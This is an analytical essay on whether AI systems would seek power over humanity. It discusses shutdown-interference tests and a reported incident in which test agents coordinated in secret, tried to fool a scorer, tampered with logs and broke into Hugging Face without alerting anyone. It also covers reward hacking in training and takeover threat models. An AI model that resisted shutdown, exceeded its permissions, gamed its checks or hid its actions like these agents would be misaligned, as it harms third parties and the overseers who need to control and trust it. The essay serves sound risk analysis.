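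*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes several later tests that come closer to observing behaviour. In one from 2026, researchers gave models tools and an unfinished task in an environment with an explicit shutdown mechanism, and some models interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish the task. In another, researchers asked models whether one piece of software should replace another, and swapped the roles to see whether a model judged differently when it faced replacement itself. A third group of researchers studied cases in which a model acted to preserve a different model.

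The first of these tests resembles Russell's coffee robot, because the unfinished task alone could explain the interference. Preserving another model is harder to explain this way, unless the other model is useful for the task. That behaviour might reflect something like loyalty, or a pattern the model learned from stories.

These tests also share the weakness that researchers invent the situation. If a scenario contains little except a task and a threat of shutdown, the model may treat the threat as another obstacle it is meant to overcome, or respond as it would to fiction. The Qwen study, in which a small model chose between the words KEEP and STOP, similarly warns that choosing KEEP doesn't show that the model has a self-preservation objective. The tests are better evidence that models can produce this behaviour than that they often would in ordinary use.

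### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of AI agents overreached in a way nobody had planned. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw, and a hidden code called a flag proves that it has succeeded. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet.

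Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents working on these looked for other ways to pass, and some found they could leave messages for each other in a system that supplied them with software.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, investigate on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity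 on its own systems until 19 July.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have earned full marks by handing in the flags, because OpenAI wasn't using a scorer to reject flags obtained in the wrong way. But the agents believed that such a scorer would read the record of their work, so they spent days trying to find out how it worked and how to fool it.

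### What the agents seemed to be after

Most of the evidence about motives comes from the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
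| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, although some of the attackers ran on the same model. They thought it sometimes accepted the agents' point of view too readily, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

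Even so, it seems clear that the agents were mainly trying to solve the tests they had been set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and its technical report calls the actions a by-product of trying to solve the tests. Hugging Face came to a similar view. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

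In their August investigation, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical. This makes it hard to believe Fortune's suggestion in July that the models might not have thought of their work as cheating. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another objected to a plan to email a researcher for access to some data, and the agent that had suggested it dropped the idea. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and none of them tried to alert a human. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

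### Power-seeking or stubbornness

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, stubborn pursuit of a task can itself lead an agent to seek power, and in this case it did. The agents were not assigned to collect login details, gain administrator access or tamper with the records of their own actions, but they did all of these things because they thought it might help. Two-thirds of those in the sample showed a broad interest in infrastructure or login details, often without a clear idea of how they would use them. The incident therefore seems to be good evidence for a limited version of step 2, that systems pursuing a goal will find reasons to seek power.

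This is much weaker evidence for step 3, that AI systems will seek power to the point of disempowering humanity. An agent that had directed much of the earlier work on the message board hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that valued power for its own sake would have had less reason to lose interest. The attempts at concealment were also mostly aimed at automatic scoring and security checks. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, though they warn that their searches might have missed stronger examples.

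The agents' attitude to their own survival is harder to fit into either picture. Many agreed to risky experiments that could end their run and their chance of passing, so that the others could learn something. Some believed they had already seen the flag in a way the scorer would penalise, so they had little to lose. That fits Omohundro's argument, in which survival is valuable only as a means. But an agent that cared only about passing its own test would have had no reason to help the others. Agents wrote about fairness, altruism and helping their "peers", and one gave up a very large remaining budget after others urged it to.

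OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and that they extended this habit to the message board. The models may also have absorbed human loyalty from human text, although OpenAI's explanation is simpler. In either case, the agents look more like collections of learned tendencies than optimisers with one clear objective.

This should not reassure sceptics much. The bundle included some moral scruples, but these stopped very few agents. Like the tulip-growing AI when W was small, the agents gave some weight to leaving other people's property alone, but not enough. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack joined in, so their failures did not scatter in different directions, as the hot-mess theory might suggest they would.

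Hägele and colleagues believed that training had rewarded roughly the right thing in their own tests, but they worry that where it doesn't, consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the wrong thing in the research model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden piece of software by testing how it responded. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it, which earned a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer it was using and changed the time directly, which was also rewarded. This kind of probing became more common over at least one training run.

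This is the danger described in the argument from long tasks, that training on realistic work could reward a system for getting round obstacles. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they had a larger reasoning budget, and that 93% of the tasks discussed there were ones no model had ever solved. Persistence is useful when a task is difficult but possible, but an agent that persists at an impossible task will eventually try things other than solving it.

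This case gives some support to Crawford's claim that an innocent goal becomes dangerous only under extreme pressure to optimise. The agents had huge budgets, tasks they couldn't complete and fewer safeguards than usual, and OpenAI describes this as an outlier. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, running the models with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But Crawford also expected people to avoid creating such pressure because nobody would pay for it, whereas OpenAI created it unintentionally in what it considered a routine test.

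The surrounding instructions had a large effect, which suggests that these tendencies depend heavily on context, as shard theory would predict. Good behaviour in one setting is therefore limited evidence about behaviour in another. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour, and they had no access to the research model. According to The Decoder, METR says that a thorough inquiry would require running the models involved and trying to reproduce what they did in similar situations. It would also help to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappeared.

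## Does unity of purpose decide who dominates?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no shared master plan, yet together they got much further than any of them could have alone. Humanity has done something similar on a far larger scale, without anyone planning it. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich note in *The selfish machine* that people and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the weight of the world's mammals. The survival of many wild species depends on what people decide.

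### How people came to control other species

A person alone in the wild is not especially good at surviving. *Culture*, an article by the anthropologist Robert Boyd for the Leakey Foundation, describes Sir John Franklin's 1845 Arctic expedition. Ice trapped the ship for two winters, and all 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. Yet the Central Inuit have raised their children in the same region for at least 700 years.

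Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit, but they didn't know how to live in the Arctic. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that nobody is nearly clever enough to work out alone everything needed to survive in even one habitat. People learn most of it from others, who learned it from the generation before. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich (2015) attributes humanity's spread across the globe to the "collective brains" formed by people learning from one another, not to innate intelligence.

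A collective brain doesn't need a common goal. One hunter might find a better way to attach a spearhead because he wants to impress his brother-in-law, and another might copy him because she is hungry. Their children then start with the better spear. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, innovation comes from small improvements, lucky accidents and new combinations of old ideas, and doesn't depend on any particular inventor. Variety gives people more ideas to combine, but it can make it harder for them to communicate and coordinate.

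Human differences were therefore partly a strength, and people rose to dominance without anything close to a single goal. But they did have to cooperate within their groups and trust each other enough to teach and share food.

Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived the extinctions of roughly the last 50,000 years. Losses were moderate in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia but nearly total in Australasia, and their timing varied widely by region. Small animals and plants mostly survived. Svenning and colleagues argue that changes in climate can't explain this pattern and that people were the main cause.

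The hunters needn't have wanted to wipe anything out. Suppose breeding adds at most 3% a year to a herd of 1,000 giant animals, and hunters kill 5%. The herd shrinks by about 2% a year, which a hunter might not notice, but it halves in about 34 years and falls to 10 animals in less than 230. A species that can double its numbers in a year would easily make up the same losses.

Svenning and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of the extinctions remains controversial. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, also link declines among the surviving species to human expansion rather than climate, but the two papers share several authors. Human control over large animals today is much less controversial. Europe's bison population has grown by more than 16,000% since the early 1960s, part of a wider recovery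 that Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater human tolerance.

### What carries over to AI

AI systems could build up knowledge in a similar way, but faster, and they wouldn't need to agree about anything to do it. People take years to pass on a skill and pass it on imperfectly, while a company can copy a trained model exactly, onto as many computers as it has. AI systems also start with much of what people have written down. This gives them a large advantage over Franklin's men, although writing leaves out plenty that people learn only by doing.

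The comparison is also weaker because mammoths couldn't understand what was happening to them, whereas people are building AI systems and can study them, restrict them or decide not to build the next one. For now, AI systems also depend on people to make their chips and keep the power stations running. The human case shows that a species can dominate others without a shared goal, but not that it could do so if the others could study it as it developed and controlled what it needed to run.

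### The anthill argument

In 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking asked people to imagine running a hydroelectric project that would flood an area with an anthill in it. They don't hate ants, but they flood the area anyway.

The engineer in this example has several motives, like anyone else. She may want to provide clean power, finish on time and get home for dinner. The argument depends only on the more capable party having some preferences about how things should be, acting on them, and giving too little weight to whoever is in the way. Because that party doesn't have to be an optimiser, this argument is harder to answer than the one about paperclips.

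But the engineer's preferences happen to require a lake. If she had wanted to sit on a hillside and prove theorems, the ants would have been safe. Unlike the ants, people may also be able to object, go to court or offer something in exchange, at least at first.

Ants as a group are also doing well, even though people have built over many of their nests. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect that humans would lose control than that they would go extinct. Losing control would still be bad, because people who survived only where something more powerful had no use for the land would no longer decide their own future.

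### Losing control without a takeover

AI systems might end up in charge even if none of them tried to be. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems can't work without people.

In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by doing work that companies need. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in its important jobs will lose business to one that replaces them. Wages then fall, households buy less, and companies have less reason to make things for them.

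Governments would also have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them if most of their taxes came from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue. Rulers have also always needed soldiers and police, who could refuse to fire on a crowd, and machines that replaced them might not refuse.

Ideologies that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how much harm an ideology could do. An ideology that AI systems could spread among themselves wouldn't have this limit.

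People may not be able to use one of these systems to correct another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, people would depend on the state for their income just when it no longer needed them. AI companies could meanwhile use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion.

Every AI system in this scenario could do exactly what its owner asked, and life might be very comfortable for a while. Kulveit and colleagues draw a parallel with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways livelier than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford basic necessities.

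In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that this story leaves out how people would react. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Fear of AI could therefore produce mass movements, new laws or serious conflict long before AI could run an economy.

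This criticism seems right about the feedback but less fair about the opposition, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that the same changes would weaken people's means of doing so. The outcome therefore depends on whether people act in time. A general strike, for example, is powerful only while the economy needs workers. Roland's image also fits one person at a door better than rival companies that each expect the others to go through.

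### Selection among competing AIs

Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require any AI system to be selfish. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition would make the most successful systems selfish anyway. He expects many different AI systems instead of one all-powerful machine, because companies, armies and individuals will want different things from them.

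Natural selection happens, even outside biology, wherever there is variation, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will easily meet these conditions, much as web browsers did when Chrome spread, rivals copied it and Internet Explorer died out. He calls a system "selfish" if it behaves in ways that help it spread at others' expense, whatever its intentions. For example, companies might tell some systems never to break the law and others only to avoid getting caught. The second kind will tend to do better because they have more options.

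A small advantage would be enough. Suppose 1% of AI systems have the looser rule, and companies make 10% more copies of these than of the others in each round of development. Systems with the looser rule would make up about half of the total after 49 rounds, and about 99% after 100. Hendrycks points out that AI generations could be very short, so this might not take long.

Boudry and Friederich reply that this process would be closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild. Breeders decide which animals reproduce, and often choose the gentle and obedient ones. Engineers also make deliberate changes, copy good ideas from unrelated systems and sometimes start again from scratch, so AI development lacks much of what makes natural selection produce ruthless creatures. A competitive market needn't change this if customers want obedient products. Boudry and Friederich compare AI to aviation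 and nuclear energy, which are also risky technologies that people develop under competition.

In the example above, suppose inspectors find and withdraw some of the systems with the looser rule in each round. If they catch more than about 9%, these systems lose more copies than their advantage gains them and stop spreading. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that what the selectors want decides the outcome. But withdrawing the systems that get caught favours those that hide well, so breeding for obedience may produce systems that only look obedient, a problem dog breeders face to a lesser degree.

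Boudry and Friederich do agree with the other side that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. Boudry's more recent Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), is also sceptical of instrumental convergence, and says it depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

### Many copies against a divided humanity

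In an open contest, AI systems might be much more united than people. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of one model that can work separately or together, at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Eight billion people with different languages, religions and employers would find it hard even to agree that they were in a contest.

Plural societies are difficult to take over. Someone who captures the government still has to deal with courts, regional authorities, companies, unions and foreign powers. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1940s that no central planner could gather all the knowledge an economy uses, because much of it concerns particular times and places and is scattered among millions of people. An AI trying to run everything would face the same difficulty, unless AI systems were already doing most of those people's jobs.

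AI systems might also check one another, as rival states do. Amodei doubts we can rely on this, because companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems may all fail in the same way. Suppose there are ten AI systems and each has a 10% chance of turning against people. If the chances are independent, more than half will turn in only about one case in 7,000. If a shared flaw means they turn together or not at all, all ten will turn in one case in ten.

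The systems may also come from very few base models, because training one is expensive. Amodei adds that a few hostile systems could do great damage if attack were much easier than defence. Having more good systems than bad ones doesn't help much if the bad ones can release a disease faster than the good ones can develop a vaccine.

Mowshowitz thinks the comparison with people is even less reassuring. He says people aren't very good at keeping power balanced, and the balance they do keep depends on human limits. A dictator can be in only one place at a time, has to rely on subordinates who may betray him, and eventually dies. People also have strong egalitarian instincts, and healthy adults differ relatively little in ability. One AI system could have thousands of times more hardware than another, and many of its allies could be copies of itself.

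Mowshowitz expects such copies to coordinate almost perfectly. If two identical programs face the same choice, each can predict that the other will decide as it does, so it can cooperate without guarding against cheating. Human conspirators can rarely do this. The argument is less convincing when the copies have different information, instructions or owners, because they no longer face the same choice.

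Identical programs can also have conflicting goals. Two copies of a machine whose goal is more paperclips in the world would be natural allies, but if two copies of Omohundro's chess robot played each other, each would aim to beat the other. A shared flaw in training could therefore produce ten rivals as easily as ten allies. Rivalry would make a joint takeover less likely, though people might not do well among ten hostile rivals either.

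### Whether a powerful AI would trade instead

Greater power doesn't automatically lead to conflict. People could wipe out bees but protect them because bees pollinate crops. People mostly avoid jellyfish. For an AI system, cooperating with people or avoiding them might similarly take fewer resources than fighting them.

The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why rational enemies should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to war. Suppose an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 100. The AI has a 60% chance of winning everything in a fight, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, the AI would end up with 60 − 10 = 50 and humanity with 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful division that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

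But if the AI has a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 1 in the fighting, it can expect 98 from a war. It will then accept a peaceful division only if humanity keeps 2 or less. Both sides would still prefer such a deal to war, but it leaves people with almost nothing. The argument from trade is therefore much better at showing that a powerful AI needn't attack than at showing that people would stay in charge.

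Fearon also explained why deals can fail when the balance of power is changing. If people know that the AI's chance of winning will rise from 60% to 99% next year, they have a reason to fight now, while they can still expect to get 30. The AI could try to prevent this by promising to remain generous, but people would need a reason to believe it would keep the promise once it no longer had to.

The bees' position isn't secure either, because it depends partly on nobody having built a cheaper pollinator. Kulveit and colleagues worry about humans because companies are trying to build AI that does people's work for less money.

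### How people restrain one another

People have a long record of stopping individuals from taking over. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that foraging bands are egalitarian because their members keep would-be bosses down. He called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the many dominate the few who want to dominate them. If a man starts giving orders, the others might criticise, mock or ignore him. If he continues, they might leave him behind or, in extreme cases, kill him.

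The members of such a band have many different goals, but none of them wants to be bossed about. That shared wish is enough for them to act together against a bully stronger than any one of them, even if they agree on nothing else. So Boehm's work is a good answer to the claim that a divided humanity couldn't cooperate against a common threat.

These methods have limits. They work on a bully because the band can see what he is doing, he has to sleep, and weapons make it fairly easy for a few ordinary men to kill a strong one. Larger societies with armies and grain stores have often failed to stop tyrants. An AI system that could hide its activities, keep copies of itself elsewhere and outthink everyone in the band would be harder to stop than any tyrant.

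Restraint would therefore have to come early, and there is some evidence that competition makes this difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Hendrycks and Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of competitive pressure.

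By September, however, Amodei was calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to having the evaluators regardless of what other companies did. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match this commitment. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents bypassed limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

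Not everybody wanted to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed a model of its own (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, but President Trump also said that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*). Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.

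People can evidently react quickly to an incident they can see, and fierce competitors can agree to inspections. But OpenAI decided on its pause alone, and neither the accord nor the talks with China oblige anyone to slow down. A band ganging up on a bully has a simpler task, because its members don't hope to profit from him. Amodei had argued earlier in the year that legislation was the only solution, because the least responsible companies could endanger everyone even if the others behaved well.

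### What unity adds to capability

Unity can decide the outcome between sides of similar ability. As a rough calculation, suppose each side's strength is its total ability multiplied by the share its members use together. If people and AI systems each have 100 units of ability, but people use 20% of theirs together and AI systems use 90%, the AI systems are stronger by 90 to 20. If people used 95% together, they would be slightly stronger than the AI systems.

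Now suppose the AI systems have 20,000 units. They would be stronger than a perfectly united humanity even if they combined only 1% of their ability. This is closer to the case of people and mammoths, where the gap was so large that human quarrels made little difference. The calculation ignores surprise, luck and the advantages of defence, but it suggests that unity matters most when AI systems are roughly as capable as people. Human cooperation would also be most useful then, because it could still prevent a larger gap.

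Divisions also do more harm when an opponent can exploit them. Mammoths couldn't offer one band of hunters an alliance against another, as a human enemy could. Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec Empire in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards, and succeeded largely because many thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs fought on his side. An AI system that could talk, pay and make promises could recruit people in much the same way. So even though people took over the planet while divided, they could still be too divided to resist such a system.

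People could also recruit some AI systems against others, if the systems had different aims and at least some cared about people or stood to gain from helping. People would then need to worry about what their AI allies did after the victory. The Tlaxcalans received special privileges for helping Spain defeat the Aztecs, but they still ended up under Spanish rule.

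## How much of "inevitably" the arguments support

If people can still cooperate in time to stop AI systems from gaining too large a lead, dominance isn't inevitable in the ordinary sense of the word. Few of those who warn about it say that it is. People who argue about the danger often run together four different claims:

1. AI systems will dominate humanity whatever anyone does.
2. They will do so by default, meaning unless people take effective steps to prevent it.
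3. They will probably do so.
4. They might do so, and the chance is high enough to take seriously.

An outcome can be the default, in that it will happen if nobody acts to prevent it, without being likely. One critic of Amodei's essay thinks that training vastly superhuman systems with today's degree of control would very probably lead to a takeover, but puts the overall chance of one at around 40%, because AI systems might help researchers find much better methods first.

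Yudkowsky and Soares say with great confidence that disaster is the default if superintelligence is built with something like present methods. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also conditional. Aaron Scher, who also works at MIRI, likewise says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligent AI "would go catastrophically wrong" if humanity built it with its current methods and understanding. Someone could be 95% sure of this but think there is a 60% chance that anyone will build it that way, and so put the probability of this disaster at 57%. Yudkowsky and Soares also campaign to stop people from building it, which would be pointless if nothing could change the outcome.

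Amodei and Carlsmith make only the fourth claim. Amodei denies that first principles show disaster to be even probable. Thorstad doubts that anyone has supported even the fourth claim. He points out that governments and donors now treat AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and argues that such unusual concern needs a correspondingly strong argument, which he hasn't found. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero.

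### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigned a probability to each step of the argument to make disagreements easier to locate.

Carlsmith's premises concern AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, persuasion or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Carlsmith avoids assuming that these systems maximise a utility function, so his argument doesn't depend on money pumps. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true, and all the events must happen by 2070.

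| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
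| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt some of the premises. On the second, he thinks collections of specialised programs might do most of the work people want done. On the third, he thinks developers might prevent much power-seeking by penalising any they can observe in training. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from humans losing control.

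In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

### Changing one number

Carlsmith multiplies the six probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the total. He gives the fourth premise, that the systems will seek power, a probability of 65%. Lowering it to 10% would reduce the total to 0.8%, while raising it to 100% would increase the total only to 7.9%.

The first premise also starts at 65%, so certainty about it would have the same effect. Someone filling in the table today might well choose a higher figure than Carlsmith did in 2021, since AI agents have already planned and carried out a break-in at a real company. But certainty about both premises would raise the total to only 12.2%. The two premises that Carlsmith rates at 40% have more room to rise, and doubling either one would raise the total to 10.3%.

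Very small doubts about the premises rule out "inevitably". A person who thinks each of the six premises is 90% likely, given the ones before it, should put the probability of catastrophe by this route at 53%. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, she would have to be about 99.8% sure of every premise.

Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for all the premises and got overall estimates from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. The exact figure of 5% therefore means very little, but dividing the argument into premises is more useful because two people can see which one they disagree about.

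### Whether multiplying hides part of the risk

Soares reviewed Carlsmith's draft and thought 5% was much too low. He compared their estimates using a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. That version has three premises: the systems become possible by 2070, dangerous ones are much easier to build than safe ones, and the dangerous ones disempower humanity. Carlsmith gives these probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them roughly 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

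Most of this gap comes from disagreement about how hard it is to build a safe system and how well people would cope with an unsafe one, rather than about how soon the technology arrives. If we assume that the systems become possible by 2070, Carlsmith's other two numbers imply a 7% chance of catastrophe and Soares's imply about 90%. Soares didn't expect a trillion-dollar accident to warn everybody in time, because he thought an AI able to do that much damage would probably be able to do far more. He also thought the response to Covid-19 showed that a warning might not change much. The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning, but it did far less than a trillion dollars of damage, so it doesn't settle whether he was right.

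Soares also objected to the method of splitting a conclusion into many premises that must all be true, which tends to make the conclusion look unlikely. One reason is that people are reluctant to call anything 99% certain. If someone never gives a premise more than 90%, ten premises multiply to at most 35%, however good the argument is.

The premises may also be linked, so that if one is true, the others are more likely to be true. Suppose making AI safe is either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it is hard, each of two premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying these gives 25%. But the actual chance that both are true is (0.5 × 0.9²) + (0.5 × 0.1²), or 41%. Learning that the first is true would give us good evidence that making AI safe is hard, which raises the chance of the second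 to 82%. Carlsmith's probabilities are meant to include this kind of adjustment, but he admits that it is difficult to imagine fully what one would believe after learning that the earlier premises were true.

The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. He also leaves out disasters in which no AI system seeks power, such as the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If that loss had an independent 10% chance of happening, the combined risk would be nearly 15%.

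These are good reasons not to treat 5% as a ceiling. But an argument for disaster can be misleading in the same way if it lists everything that people must get right to survive. If there are ten such things and we give each a 90% chance, disaster looks 65% likely. Carlsmith tried to guard against this sort of effect by restating his argument with fewer premises, and as a case for things going well. He was already used to his original numbers, though, and doubted that the exercise helped much.

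### Whether the premises are rated too high

Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence are to the third and fourth premises. He also expects mistakes about goals to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. Researchers trained a simple program to open chests with keys, but it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks a model that has read about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make this kind of mistake.

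He gives no numbers of his own, but if his objection lowered the third premise to 10% and the fourth to 20%, the total would be about 0.4%. After the break-in at Hugging Face, 20% seems too low for the fourth premise. His objection seems to deserve more weight on the fifth, because that premise covers the step from damage to permanent control. With 90% for the fourth premise, 10% for the fifth and Carlsmith's numbers for the rest, the total is about 1.8%.

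Carlsmith has since conceded part of the point, saying that his report somewhat neglected the detailed trade-offs an AI would face before trying to seize power. In the report, he also mentions a general suspicion that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and notes that most people he discusses the subject with are worried about it.

Still, Thorstad criticises the arguments, and a premise that nobody has established could be true. Even a 1 or 2 percent chance of permanently losing control would be a very large risk.

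### What AI researchers say when asked

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about such outcomes several times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes the newest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed answers from 1,580 people after removing those it had invited by mistake.

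Respondents to the general question estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and some very high answers raised the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of people gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

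In the previous edition, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers. Of these, 1,321 answered the general question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). So the median doubled from 5% to 10% between the two editions, while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion may be enough to move the median that far.

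Scher describes the median view as something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". AI Impacts asked a broader question, which also covered outcomes where people survive but are permanently disempowered. The question also isn't limited to AI systems that seize power. A respondent who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could give a high answer too, so we can't compare the 10% directly with Carlsmith's estimate.

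Researchers also differed widely in smaller surveys. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put it at 60% to 80%, others called it low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. But Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% saw malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years.

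### Why these numbers measure opinion

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of the chance that humans lose control to a superintelligence are too unreliable to guide policy, for reasons like the following. An insurer can base a 1% chance of a house flooding this year on how many similar houses flooded in the past, but we have no record of other civilisations that built superintelligence from which to count how many lost control. We can also check a weather forecaster who often gives a 10% chance of rain by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of those days, but a forecast about the end of human control can be tested at most once.

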